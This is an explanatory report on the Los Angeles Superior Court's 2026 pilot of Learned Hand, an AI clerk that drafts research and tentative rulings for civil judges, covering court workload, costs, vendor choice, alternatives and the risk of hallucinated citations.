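# The Los Angeles Superior Court's pilot of Learned Hand, an AI clerk for judges

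## The Los Angeles court, its civil motions and the pilot in outline

Learned Hand is a generative AI tool that processes the papers of a lawsuit and produces summaries, legal research, memos and draft orders for judges. The company that makes it, also called Learned Hand, was founded in 2024. Both are named after a celebrated US federal appeals judge of the last century. In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began a pilot of the tool with six civil judges and their research attorneys, the staff lawyers who research motions and draft memos or rulings for a judge. The Superior Court of Riverside County signed a smaller agreement the same month and has given seven attorneys access. Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder and chief executive, calls the product an "AI clerk" because it does the preparatory work of a judge's legal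 staff.

Learned Hand said in the press release announcing the Los Angeles pilot that the judges would get case information, summarization, research, analysis and help with drafting. Klapper himself once clerked for the federal appeals court on which Judge Learned Hand sat, according to LawNext's podcast interview *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026).

### The court

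Each of California's 58 counties has a trial court, called a superior court. The one in Los Angeles serves more than 10 million people from 36 courthouses spread over 4,000 square miles. Two of its supervising judges, Lawrence Riff and Yvette Verastegui, wrote in Advocate Magazine, a trial lawyers' journal, in February 2025 that the court had 582 authorized positions for judicial officers (judges, and the commissioners and others who exercise a judge's powers), a little over 30% of California's total. It also had more than 4,600 other employees and a yearly budget above one billion dollars, and it received 1.251 million new filings in what was then the latest fiscal year. The figures usually cited in 2026 are nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million filings a year.

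Most of those filings fall outside the pilot. The Criminal Division is the court's largest. The Civil Division, where the six judges sit, has more than 150 judicial officers and received 260,000 new cases in fiscal 2023–24, about a fifth of the total. Its cases range from small claims, which people mostly argue for themselves, to mass torts and business disputes with large teams of lawyers on each side. The long motion papers tend to come from what California calls unlimited civil cases, those over $35,000. The court resolved more than 72,000 of these in 2023, at an average of 9.4 hearings each, or some 680,000 hearings in all, though many will have been scheduling conferences rather than arguments over a motion. The number of hearings per case varied widely, with about 9,000 cases having one and 290 having more than a hundred.

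Against all this the pilot is small. Six judges are about 4% of the Civil Division and 1% of the court.

### From motion to signed order

A motion is a party's request that the judge make a particular order. Legaltech Hub's software directory entry *Learned Hand AI* lists several types that Learned Hand is built to handle. One is the demurrer, an argument that the complaint gives no legal ground for a claim even if every fact in it is true. Another is the motion to compel, a request that the judge order the other side to hand over evidence. In a motion for summary judgment, a party seeks judgment without a trial on the ground that no material fact is in real dispute and the law favors that party. The list also includes requests for preliminary approval of class-action settlements. The Los Angeles court has said it will use the tool mainly on civil motions, and has mentioned summary judgment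 and class settlements in particular.

A party filing a motion to compel, for example, submits a notice with the hearing date, a brief on the law, and sworn declarations with exhibits attached. Under California's Code of Civil Procedure, these papers are due at least 16 court days before the hearing, the opposition nine court days before, and the reply five. Summary judgment has a longer timetable. The court therefore has the complete set for about one working week before the hearing, along with the papers for every other motion on that week's calendar.

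The research attorney does most of the work during that week. The attorney reads both sides' papers, checks whether the cases they cite support the points the lawyers make, searches for authority that both sides missed, and writes a memo recommending a result. Often the judge can turn the memo directly into a ruling. The judge reads it, consults the underlying papers as needed, and settles on a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that a California judge may issue before the hearing and may change afterwards. At the hearing the lawyers argue, usually about the parts of the tentative ruling that hurt them. The judge then adopts the ruling, changes it or takes more time to think, and signs the order.

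Learned Hand is used at the research attorney's stage of the work. A judge or an attorney uploads the papers, and the software returns an organized record, research, an analysis and a draft. According to *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, radio station KFI AM 640's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the tool can also use samples of a judge's earlier writing to shape the draft in that judge's style. The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., compared this to the help that judges have long had from research attorneys and law clerks. The tasks are similar, but because judges in Los Angeles have access to the tool themselves, a draft can reach a judge without any research attorney having read the file. Attorneys at the Riverside court use the tool mostly for research memos, and that court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, says they do not draft tentative rulings with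 it.

### What a tentative ruling does

In Santa Clara County, a tentative ruling becomes the court's order without a hearing unless a party contests it in the way the rules prescribe. Judges there post their tentatives on the Superior Court's *Civil & Probate Tentative Rulings* page after 2 p.m. on the court day before the hearing. California's rules of court also let a court choose a system in which the tentative has no final force until the hearing. In Los Angeles, judges commonly invite the parties to "submit on the tentative", which means to accept it without argument.

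Under either system, a tentative ruling that nobody contests becomes the decision, in the words the judge posted the day before. A party that contests it has an evening to prepare and begins the hearing against a written result. So many motions are in effect decided when the judge approves the tentative, and the hearing is a chance to undo it. The AI draft comes just before that approval. Court officials say that judges in the pilot must review and edit any such draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

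It is unclear whether any AI draft has yet become a tentative ruling. The fullest account of the pilot is *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, by Mihalovich and Johnson, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. The court gave them two descriptions that seem to conflict. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said that the six judges and their attorneys were primarily using the tool to conduct research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said that testing takes place on motions that judges have already decided, apart from live cases, and that the court is "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service. Both could be true if the judges are drafting practice rulings on old motions. But the contract permits testing on live cases, and both the Los Angeles and Riverside courts refused to say whether plaintiffs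 know of any testing on their cases. The requirement to edit each draft before it becomes a tentative ruling would also serve little purpose if the tool were tested only on decided motions, unless the court wrote it with later use in mind.

### Language models and invented cases

Learned Hand runs on a combination of large language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A large language model is a mathematical function with many billions of numerical settings, which come from training on an enormous body of text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the fragment that actually followed, then adjusts the settings to make that fragment slightly more probable. Further training tunes the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate as good. To write, the software calculates a probability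 for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The model doesn't look anything up in that loop. This matters in law because legal citations follow such a regular format. *Morrow v. Superior Court*, 30 Cal.App.4th 1252, a real California case, is cited in the standard way, with two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports and a page number. A model trained on a great many of these citations can produce another in the right format, with believable names, for a case that doesn't exist. Such output is usually called a hallucination, meaning a statement presented as fact that is false or made up. Daniel Ho, faculty director of Stanford's RegLab, made a related point in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), about a judge who had consulted chatbots on the meaning of words. Ho said it is a mistake to treat chatbots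 as "a lookup engine for American English", because that ignores how companies train and tune them.

Developers can supply the model with the case file and a library of real decisions, tell it to work only from those, and check the citations afterwards. These steps help a great deal to prevent citations to cases that do not exist, but they help less to prevent misstatements of what a real case held, which a reader can find only by opening the case.

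Such errors do get into court papers. The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of instances in which litigants, lawyers or judges made mistakes with AI, and by May 2026 nearly 90 of them came from state and federal courts in California. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) recounts how Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had to explain a flawed opinion to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals blamed an intern's use of generative AI and banned staff from using it for research and drafting. These cases aren't evidence of Learned Hand's own error rate, which depends on how the company feeds and checks the models.

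### Chronology

- August 11, 2025: Learned Hand (2025) announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court. It followed a trial in which the users compared the tool's output with the court's own work in past cases.
- February 2026: the Los Angeles pilot began, at a price of a little over $300,000, and Riverside signed its agreement.
- March 2026: some Los Angeles judges first heard of the contract when the two heads of the Criminal Division described it on their annual tour of the courthouses. At a luncheon the two also raised a possible future use in criminal cases.
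- March 18, 2026: the company and the court announced the pilot, about a month after it had started. The Los Angeles Times reported on it the same day. The legal newspaper's story, Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026), followed on March 19 and also put the start in February.
- April 2026: Klapper gave the LawNext interview.
- May 26, 2026: CalMatters published its investigation.
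- June 16, 2026: the Times of San Diego ran the investigation in Spanish, as Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*.
- August 20, 2026: in the wider debate over AI in courts, Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, called the options now open to judges unsatisfactory. They proposed a secure place for testing the strongest models, under the judiciary's own control.
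- Early 2027: the Los Angeles pilot is due to end.

News of the pilot itself seems to stop in June. As of early December 2026, neither the court nor the company appears to have announced a result, an extension or an early end.

### The public record

Outsiders have few sources of information about the pilot. The company issued a press release that included statements from the court's leaders, and Klapper, Slayton and a few others gave interviews. CalMatters obtained contracts, as well as emails between Klapper and executives of the Riverside court. These documents are the most useful sources because they were written to do business, not to address the public. Outsiders know only from them, for instance, that the Los Angeles court may test the tool on live cases.

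There are no published test results. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had released no findings when CalMatters reported in May. Slayton said the court would evaluate the tool every quarter but did not specify how. For now, every favorable statement about the quality of the drafts comes from the seller or a customer.

The critics have a different weakness: they speak from outside the pilot. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, has read the contract. One judge who voiced concern anonymously to the Los Angeles Times is not in the pilot. John Kralik, who spent sixteen years on the Los Angeles bench, writes in *Keep humans on the bench* that he learned of it in retirement from a newspaper headline. Their objections are mostly about what a ready-made draft does to a judge, which they can argue without having tried the software. They have no more data than anyone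 else on whether the drafts are any good.

The press release attributes the line "judges make the final decisions" to Klapper in the body text but to Presiding Judge Sergio Tapia in the large-type quotation above it. The court's own commitment does not depend on who said this, because Slayton also stated in the release that generative AI "will not make judicial decisions or replace judicial discretion".

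## Deciding whether the court needs an AI clerk

The argument for the pilot starts with workload. The Los Angeles court receives 1.2 million filings a year, or roughly 2,000 for each of its nearly 600 judicial officers if divided evenly. A California judicial officer is available for work about 212 days a year, so each would receive more than nine new cases a day. No one could read nine sets of motion papers a day, but most filings never lead to a contested motion.

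### Minutes per case

The Judicial Council, the policymaking body of California's courts, has measured how much of a judge's time each type of case takes. For four weeks in August and September 2025, more than 650 judicial officers in 17 superior courts logged their hours. Consultants combined the logs with data that Los Angeles had gathered on its own in 2024. The council's *Materials for August 20, 2026* (2026) includes a draft report on the results. For each type of case, the consultants divided the time spent by the number of filings. They calculated that a judicial officer has 91,372 minutes a year for cases, after leave, breaks and meetings. The last column below shows that total divided by the minutes per filing.

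| Type of case | Judicial minutes per filing | Filings that would fill one judge's year |
|---|---|---|
| Infraction | 1.35 | about 67,700 |
| Limited civil (up to $35,000), except evictions | 17 | about 5,400 |
| Eviction | 27 | about 3,400 |
| Small claims | 41 | about 2,200 |
| Unlimited civil | 119 | about 770 |
| Felony | 274 | about 330 |
| Complex civil | 339 | about 270 |

Infractions, mostly traffic tickets, make up 58.3% of filings statewide. A judge could dispose of 2,000 of them in just over six working days, but 2,000 unlimited civil cases would take more than two and a half years. The average of 2,000 filings per judge is therefore almost no guide to the workload of the six judges in the pilot.

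A rough estimate for the Civil Division doesn't suggest a large shortage of judges. At 119 minutes each, the 72,000 unlimited cases that the court resolved in 2023 would occupy about 94 judges full time. The division's other filings, some 188,000 a year at 17 to 41 minutes each, would occupy another 35 to 84. The total is 129 to 178 judges, and the division has just over 150. The estimate mixes different years and applies statewide averages to Los Angeles.

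These figures can't rule out a need for an AI clerk either. The minutes in the table measure the time judges now give each case, and the draft report warns against reading them as the time a case ought to get. If judges skim because their calendars are full, the average falls and the court looks adequately staffed. An unlimited case averages 9.4 hearings and 119 minutes of a judge's time, which is less than 13 minutes per hearing, including all the reading and writing and any trial. Scheduling conferences take up few of those minutes, so substantive motions get more. Even so, a judge can hardly get through a thick summary judgment file in that time unless someone else has read most of it first.

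The time study covered only judicial officers, not research attorneys. In an accompanying survey, judges named shortages of research attorneys, clerks, interpreters and other staff among the reasons cases take more of their time. Motions per research attorney would therefore be a better guide than filings per judge to whether Los Angeles needs Learned Hand.

Time per case has also grown more in some other case types than in civil cases. For unlimited civil cases, it is within 20% of the figure in the previous study, from 2018. Complex civil cases, the category that usually includes class actions, were the only type in which time per case fell by more than 20%. In the survey, 16% of respondents said civil cases had become more time-consuming, while 52% said criminal cases had. The Los Angeles data are two years old, though, and may not reflect a recent change.

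So any new pressure on civil judges probably comes from the number of cases. In the Daily Journal's *Attorneys welcome LA Superior Court reforms but warn backlogs persist* (2025), court spokesman Oftring said civil filings had risen 13% in a year, with unlimited cases up 11% and limited cases up 30%. Those figures are consistent only if limited cases are about a tenth of the total, which seems low for this court. The 11% rise in unlimited cases is the relevant figure for the pilot's motions.

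Oftring gave no count of motions waiting for a hearing, but lawyers described the wait. Olivier Taillieu, a Los Angeles litigator, told the Daily Journal that it is hard to get a hearing on a motion before the trial date. Lawyers book a hearing for after the trial date, then ask the court to postpone the trial. An AI clerk would help if judges hear few motions because preparing for each takes so long, but faster drafts would change little if the limit is hours in the courtroom. The lawyers in the article complained at length about delay, but nearly all were also uneasy about the court's AI plans. Taillieu objected in particular to software sending its analysis to judges without a staff attorney checking it first.

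### Whether AI is adding lawsuits

Generative AI may be one cause of the growth, because it lets people without a lawyer write a plausible complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) in minutes. The closest evidence to Los Angeles comes from a November 2026 study by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its RegLab. The researchers estimated how many complaints from four state trial courts, including those of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, contained AI-assisted writing.

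Ordinary AI detectors do badly on legal text, which has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that the researchers needed documents known to come from AI and found them in Charlotin's database of filings with invented citations. They used nearly 1,000 of these, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). They added control documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A second tool, ScoreMix, adjusts a detector's scores and estimates what share of a batch of complaints is more like the filings with fake citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

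In Santa Clara, the share of civil complaints showing signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) also reports over a third for this year's civil suits in both counties, excluding debt collection. Focal News reports that among people in Santa Clara who represented themselves, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of complaints by lawyers also showed signs of AI. If the overall share is only somewhat above a third, lawyers must have filed most of the AI-assisted complaints, even though people without lawyers use AI at a much higher rate.

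Depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, which the researchers call a warning for all work of this kind. They consider their own estimates conservative. A bigger limitation for judging workload is that the study measures how people write complaints, and an AI-assisted complaint may replace one that the same person would have filed anyway. Daniel Ho, a co-author, said many people without lawyers use AI where they once used an internet search or a library, and that it could improve their complaints.

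Evidence that people are filing more suits comes from the federal courts. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people who represented themselves was about 11% for two decades and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The rise came in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to tell a clear story in a standard form, and was essentially absent from patent and securities cases. These litigants also generated more work within each case. By mid-2025, the total number of docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, from the first 180 days of their cases was 158% above its level before AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of federal filings, found nearly the same increase in the share of self-represented cases, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

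Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to the tools at once, leaving no comparison group. They expect a larger effect in state courts, where fees are mostly lower and the rules simpler. They also ran a detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found AI text in 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes this method because detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and miss paraphrased AI text. The filing counts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a detector.

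The evidence linking AI to the rise in filings is weaker for state courts as a whole. New civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, and contract disputes drove the increase. Those disputes include debt collection suits, which companies file in bulk and had automated before ChatGPT. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that court administrators don't know for certain whether AI is responsible.

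One figure repeated in the press, for employment suits filed by people without lawyers, deserves less trust. *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, says these suits rose from 4,100 one year to 6,400 the next, "a 49% jump". Those counts give an increase of 56%, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. The error is in the firm's own article, which says only that the firm compiled the data. The legal analytics company Lex Machina counted 2,052 such suits in 2021 and 4,388 in 2025, as cited in FordHarrison's *Hey Claude, Write Me a Lawsuit*. Both sources show an increase, but their counts for 2025 differ by about 2,000 suits.

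Judges in the Judicial Council's survey mentioned AI-generated filings by people without lawyers as one reason cases now take longer. Focus groups later discussed self-represented litigants mainly in family, juvenile, mental health and eviction cases. The pilot's motions come from a different part of the docket, where both sides often have lawyers.

### Software or more judges

Klapper, Learned Hand's chief executive, argues that courts cannot hire fast enough to keep up. The evidence on judges mostly supports him. If unlimited civil filings in Los Angeles kept rising 11% a year, the court would need about ten more judges every year to spend the same time on each case. Instead, it has been losing judges. The Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court sees wave of retirements as longtime judges depart* (2026) counted 20 departures for the year by May, and the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial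 Vacancy Report* (2026) lists 23 empty judgeships in Los Angeles on August 1.

His argument is weaker for research attorneys, whose work the product does. A court with enough money can hire them itself, without a new law or an appointment by the governor. A fair comparison would be between the pilot, at a little over $300,000, and the hours of research that the same sum would buy from lawyers.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, focuses on the people waiting for rulings. Her former court began using Learned Hand in 2025. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, McCormack (2026) responds to a column by the retired appellate justice Arthur Gilbert, who was dismayed at how well ChatGPT imitated his style. She thinks he should worry about the current state of the courts. Her examples include a single mother whose summary judgment motion has sat for 14 months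 and a defendant whose motion has waited two years because nobody has time to read it. She gives no source for these examples, which seem to be illustrations.

Her opponents' own courthouse offers better support for her point. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt collection cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, a win for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. They found that the court should not have granted judgment in 4% of the cases, that 10% called for a smaller award, and that 32% had errors the plaintiff should have corrected first. These are real harms under the present system, and people checking such files with an AI assistant made fewer mistakes on some tasks. But a contested motion, unlike a default case, has an opponent who can point out errors,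 so the audit makes a better case for software that checks uncontested paperwork than for software that drafts rulings on summary judgment.

McCormack's other points have less to do with Los Angeles motions. She cites a Gallup finding that only 35% of Americans have confidence in the courts. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Poll finds rising public trust in LA County Superior Court* reports that 67% of respondents to a poll commissioned by the court had "a great deal" or "some" trust in it, though that is an easier question to say yes to. She also describes high rates of trauma among judges, which presumably come more from violent crime and family cases than from motions to compel. She invokes Jevons' paradox, that people use more of a resource once it becomes cheaper to use, as reassurance that judges will keep their jobs. If she is right, quicker rulings would lead people to file more lawsuits,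 and some of the backlog would return.

Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, wants the state to pay for more judges instead. He writes that California needs at least 100 more judges and justices, and that the officials whose policies created the workload should fund them. He gives no source, but the number is reasonable. The council's 2022 assessment found a need for 98 more judicial officers, and its 2026 draft puts the need at 159 judgeships across 18 courts.

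Los Angeles might get few of those judges. In 2022 the inland counties of San Bernardino and Riverside were short 30 and 22 judges, far more than any other county, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Inland Empire Courts Still Strained by Judge Shortage, Chief Justice Warns*. The more immediate step for Los Angeles is to fill the 23 existing judgeships that are vacant, nearly four times the number of judges in the pilot.

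The shortage is easier to document in Riverside, the other county testing Learned Hand. HSJ Chronicle reports that judges there dismissed 437 misdemeanor and 57 felony cases over a little more than two years because calendars were too crowded. The county's judicial positions were all filled at the time, but the state had never created enough of them. But the dismissed cases were criminal, and faster research memos would not have provided the missing judges or courtrooms.

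## Choosing the company and signing the contract

The company that sold Learned Hand to the court was about two years old when the pilot began, and it sells only to courts. Before founding it, Shlomo Klapper clerked for Judge Steven Menashi on the Second Circuit, where Judge Learned Hand once served, according to Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*, a conference biography. He also litigated business disputes at the law firm Quinn Emanuel and worked with commercial and government customers at the data-analysis company Palantir.

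Much less is public about the rest of the company. Legaltech Hub describes a team that includes former law clerks and staff attorneys. In its profile on a legal news site, Learned Hand claims that former judges also helped create the product, but it doesn't appear to have named them or published a headcount. Signalbase, a website that tracks startup funding, reports a $100,000 investment but gives no date or investor. This is weak evidence, and the company may well have raised more. If it hasn't, the Los Angeles contract is worth three times its outside funding, and the court depends on a supplier with very little money in reserve.

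Neither Learned Hand nor the press seems to have named any customers other than the Michigan Supreme Court and the courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties. In the March press release, the company counted the Michigan Supreme Court and, separately, trial courts in 10 states. According to KFI AM 640's summary, Klapper counts court systems in 10 states, including Michigan's Supreme Court. According to the Stanford biography, the courts in those 10 states serve more than 20 million Americans. Los Angeles County and Michigan have about 10 million residents each, and Riverside County has another 2.5 million. If the total includes them, the customers in the remaining states must be small courts. If it doesn't, the company has a large business that nobody has described.

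In the Daily Journal podcast episode *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chambers* (2026), Klapper argues that tools built for lawyers do not suit judges. His argument has some merit, because a litigator wants the best case for one side, while a judge needs to compare both sides' claims with the record and the legal test for that particular motion. But selling only to courts disadvantages everyone else in the courtroom. Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, points out that litigants can use Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, to check a judge's work, but they can't buy Learned Hand.

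### The price in Los Angeles

The contract is worth roughly $314,000, according to Mihalovich and Johnson, and runs from February 2026 into early 2027. That is about 0.03% of the court's annual budget, which exceeds $1 billion, and about $52,000 for each of the six judges. The judges' research attorneys also use the tool. If each judge works with one, the cost per user is about $26,000.

The same money would pay for about two research attorneys. Los Angeles County Superior Court's job posting *Supervising Research Attorney* (2026) offers $151,663 to $210,024 a year for the grade above research attorney. The court's *Law Clerk* posting offers $89,485 to $94,477 for a temporary, more junior post. Monterey County Superior Court's *Research Attorney* (2026) offers $62.34 to $79.58 an hour for the research attorney job in a much smaller county, or about $130,000 to $166,000 for a full-time year.

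| Post | Yearly pay | Pilot's cost per judge ($52,333) as a share of pay | Posts that $314,000 would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law clerk, Los Angeles | $89,485–$94,477 | 55–58% | 3.3–3.5 |
| Research attorney, Monterey | about $130,000–$166,000 | 32–40% | 1.9–2.4 |
| Supervising research attorney, Los Angeles | $151,663–$210,024 | 25–35% | 1.5–2.1 |

These salaries exclude pensions and health benefits, so the real number of posts would be lower.

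At Monterey's hourly rates, the tool would have to save roughly 660 to 840 hours of attorney time per judge to pay for itself, or 13 to 16 hours a week over a year. The number would be lower if the calculation included attorneys' benefits or any time the judge saves. An attorney who spends most of the week writing memos could conceivably save that much time, but the hours spent checking the software's work must be subtracted from the savings.

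The contract price also leaves out part of the cost. Kralik mentions that the court provides court files and support staff. Judges and attorneys must learn the tool and review its drafts, and someone must do the quarterly evaluations that David Slayton, the court's executive officer, has promised.

The $314,000 price is a poor guide to the cost of a permanent service, because software companies usually charge less per user as the number of users grows, and some of the money may pay for setting up the system. At the same rate per judge, covering 150 civil judges would cost nearly $8 million a year.

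### Riverside's smaller test

Riverside is paying $10,000 for seven users, or about $1,400 each. The users are civil and probate attorneys (probate covers wills, estates and guardianships). Even if Los Angeles has twelve users, it is paying about 18 times as much per person.

That gap doesn't prove that Los Angeles overpaid. The two agreements may cover different periods and different amounts of work by the company, and the Los Angeles contract includes a plan for tests in other divisions. The company may also have offered Riverside a low price to win more business later. In emails to Riverside, Klapper proposed to start with one common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes."

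Riverside has also asked for less, requesting research memos but no tentative rulings. Galkin, its chief executive, described the exercise to Mihalovich and Johnson as "kicking the tires." He said the court had set no criteria for expansion because it was still asking whether the product helps staff at all. $10,000 seems a reasonable amount to spend on answering such a basic question.

### Why civil motions came first

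Klapper suggested that Sarah Hodgson, another Riverside executive, list the motions and tasks "that generate the most pain." About two weeks later she named discovery motions, which concern disputes over the evidence each side must hand over, and motions for attorney fees. Los Angeles instead chose to focus on summary judgment and the approval of class-action settlements. Legaltech Hub's list of what the product covers includes both of the Los Angeles choices and motions to compel, the most common kind of discovery motion, but not attorney fee motions.

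Summary judgment is an understandable place to use software. The papers can run to hundreds of pages, and California requires the moving party to list every fact it calls undisputed, with the evidence for each, and the opponent to respond to each one. A program can match the listed facts to the exhibits and show where the two sides disagree. But a mistake could lead the judge to wrongly grant the motion, which would deny the losing party a trial.

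A judge must approve a class-action settlement because a few people have sued on behalf of many, and the deal will bind class members who have never met the lawyers. By this stage the lawyers on both sides want approval, so often nobody files an opposition, and the judge may be the only person looking for problems. Software could help check that the payments, fees and notices add up, but it is less likely to catch what the lawyers left out.

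Ho and Martin found this weakness when they gave a model the briefs and main precedents in a federal appeal and had it write questions for the judges to ask. An issue that filled half the briefs got about half the questions, whereas human judges often use a hearing to ask about what the parties avoided. The experiment is only indirect evidence about Learned Hand because it used a general model and a contested appeal. But an unopposed settlement gives a model even less to work with.

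The usual argument for starting with civil cases is that nobody goes to prison over them. District Attorney Nathan Hochman calls civil law "everything other than liberty." He also thinks AI is better suited to low-level, repetitive tasks than to analyzing a case and reaching conclusions. By that test, Riverside's discovery motions are a better place to start than summary judgment, because most discovery disputes don't decide the outcome of the case.

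### Who knew about the contract

Most of the court's judges had no part in the purchase. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, told Mihalovich and Johnson that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. One reason for such limits is that a judge who bargains with a company might later have to hear its lawsuit. Jessner also said she had only recently learned that the court might use the tool outside the civil division.

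The limits on negotiating would keep a judge out of the bargaining, but they are no obvious reason to withhold the terms of a signed contract. By March, when the pilot was under way, the two heads of the Criminal Division knew enough about it to brief colleagues who had never heard of it. So the people who could best say what a draft ruling needs had little chance to shape the terms, and the chair of a technology committee learned the contract's full scope late.

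It is also unclear how the court chose Learned Hand. Klapper said in the press release that the court had put the company through "a rigorous evaluation," but neither side seems to have described it or said whether other companies competed.

Some of the spending should become public, because state law requires the Judicial Council of California to report each year to the legislature's budget committee and the State Auditor on trial courts' contracts and payments. The 2025 report stops at June 2025, before the pilot, so any payment the court made to Learned Hand by June 2026 should be in the next one. That report can confirm the amounts and the type of service, but not why the court chose this supplier.

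### The other options

Many California courts that use AI have bought it from companies larger than Learned Hand. Of the 51 superior courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests by May, roughly a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Microsoft's Copilot is a general assistant that works inside ordinary office software. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have added AI to their legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw. Thomson Reuters sells courts CoCounsel Legal, which draws on Westlaw's library. It also advertises security certifications and a customer support team of more than 200 people, which a two-year-old company like Learned Hand would struggle to match.

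A vendor's size and good library haven't guaranteed good answers. Ho and Martin cite an evaluation, which Ho co-wrote, in which leading AI research products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. In another test, Westlaw's tool for surveying statutes had to find every federal crime in the US Code. It found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In the summer of 2026, Ho and Martin asked the Westlaw tool to compare ten states' open meeting laws. For Pennsylvania it analyzed a law on municipal pension funding, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but its answer was substantially better on at least seven of the states.

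These results are a reason to test before buying, but they don't show that Learned Hand is the better purchase. Surveying the laws of many states is different from analyzing one motion under California law, and nobody ran Learned Hand through the same tests. Ho also directs the Stanford lab that built its own statute-research system, so he is not a neutral judge of competing products. Ho and Martin worry more generally that new abilities have tended to reach general-purpose models before specialized legal products. That could apply to Learned Hand, which builds its product on other companies' models.

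A court system can also make its own tool. New Jersey's courts put a commercial language model inside their own secure network, where only judiciary staff can use it to upload and query documents. The pilot began in early 2025 with 11 people, and more than 2,000 now use the tool, according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. Administrators there say they involved judges from the start and worked out guidance with the state bar association. The number of users doesn't show whether the tool improves their work. New Jersey's tool does cast doubt on the claim, in Ambrogi's introduction to his LawNext interview with Klapper, that Learned Hand is "the only AI built exclusively for the judiciary."

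Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run a "playground", a secure website where judges and staff can try models from several companies. This is an option between buying a finished product and building one. The judiciary would control the logins, the rules and the records of each test, and rent the models under centrally negotiated contracts. A judge could put one research question to several models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps behind each answer, and compare the results with conventional research or a known outcome. The system would record which version of a model gave each answer, because an update can make a result impossible to repeat.

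Ho and Martin would start with public records only. Their contracts would forbid companies from keeping what judges type or training on it, and would require them to give notice of important changes to their models. They also want terms that make it harder for a company to give judges a different product from everyone else's. They cite Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never came. More and more lawsuits involve AI companies, and a judge who has seen only a special version of a model could misjudge what the ordinary one does.

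Stanford already runs a playground of this kind. Its staff lightly modified a free, open-source interface, and one or two full-time engineers now maintain it with some part-time and contract help. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff, while the Los Angeles pilot costs about $26,000 a month for six judges and their attorneys. This comparison makes Stanford's playground look like a better deal than it is, because it leaves out the engineers' pay and because many of those 40,000 people probably use the service lightly. Learned Hand also does more than a chat window, since it organizes the file and prepares a draft for the type of motion. But a playground would let judges see how models differ. Learned Hand combines models from three companies into one product, so a judge who gets a bad draft may never learn which model caused the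 problem.

The proposal appeared in August 2026, six months after Los Angeles signed, and it mostly concerns the federal courts. But an earlier version of the idea was available before the court signed. In January 2025, the National Center for State Courts announced a private test site where judges and court staff can upload documents and try different language models (*AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*, 2025). The site would not have produced motion-specific drafts, but the court could have used it to learn what an ordinary model does with a motion before paying for a specialized one.

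### Who should pay for the test

Kralik thinks the court shouldn't pay for the pilot at all. He writes that court officials answer worries about it by saying they are only testing, and that in that case "Learned Hand should be paying the court for its assistance." He sees no need for taxpayers to help refine a product that private investors would fund anyway. Neither the company nor the court seems to have replied in public. McCormack's defense of AI clerks appeared four months before Kralik's column and doesn't discuss who should pay.

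If the six judges use the tool only on motions already decided, as a court spokesperson said, the court gets no help with its current workload for its $314,000, and Kralik is right that it is paying to find out whether someone else's product works. If the judges also use it on pending motions, the court gets some help with that workload, but officials can no longer answer critics by saying that this is only a test.

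A court has decent reasons to pay the company something. If it took money from the company instead, it would have a financial interest in a product its judges rely on, and litigants could fairly complain. A free trial would be less awkward, but the court might still feel it owed a favor to a company hoping for a larger contract. Paying also puts the court in a better position to insist on terms, including limits on what the company does with court files.

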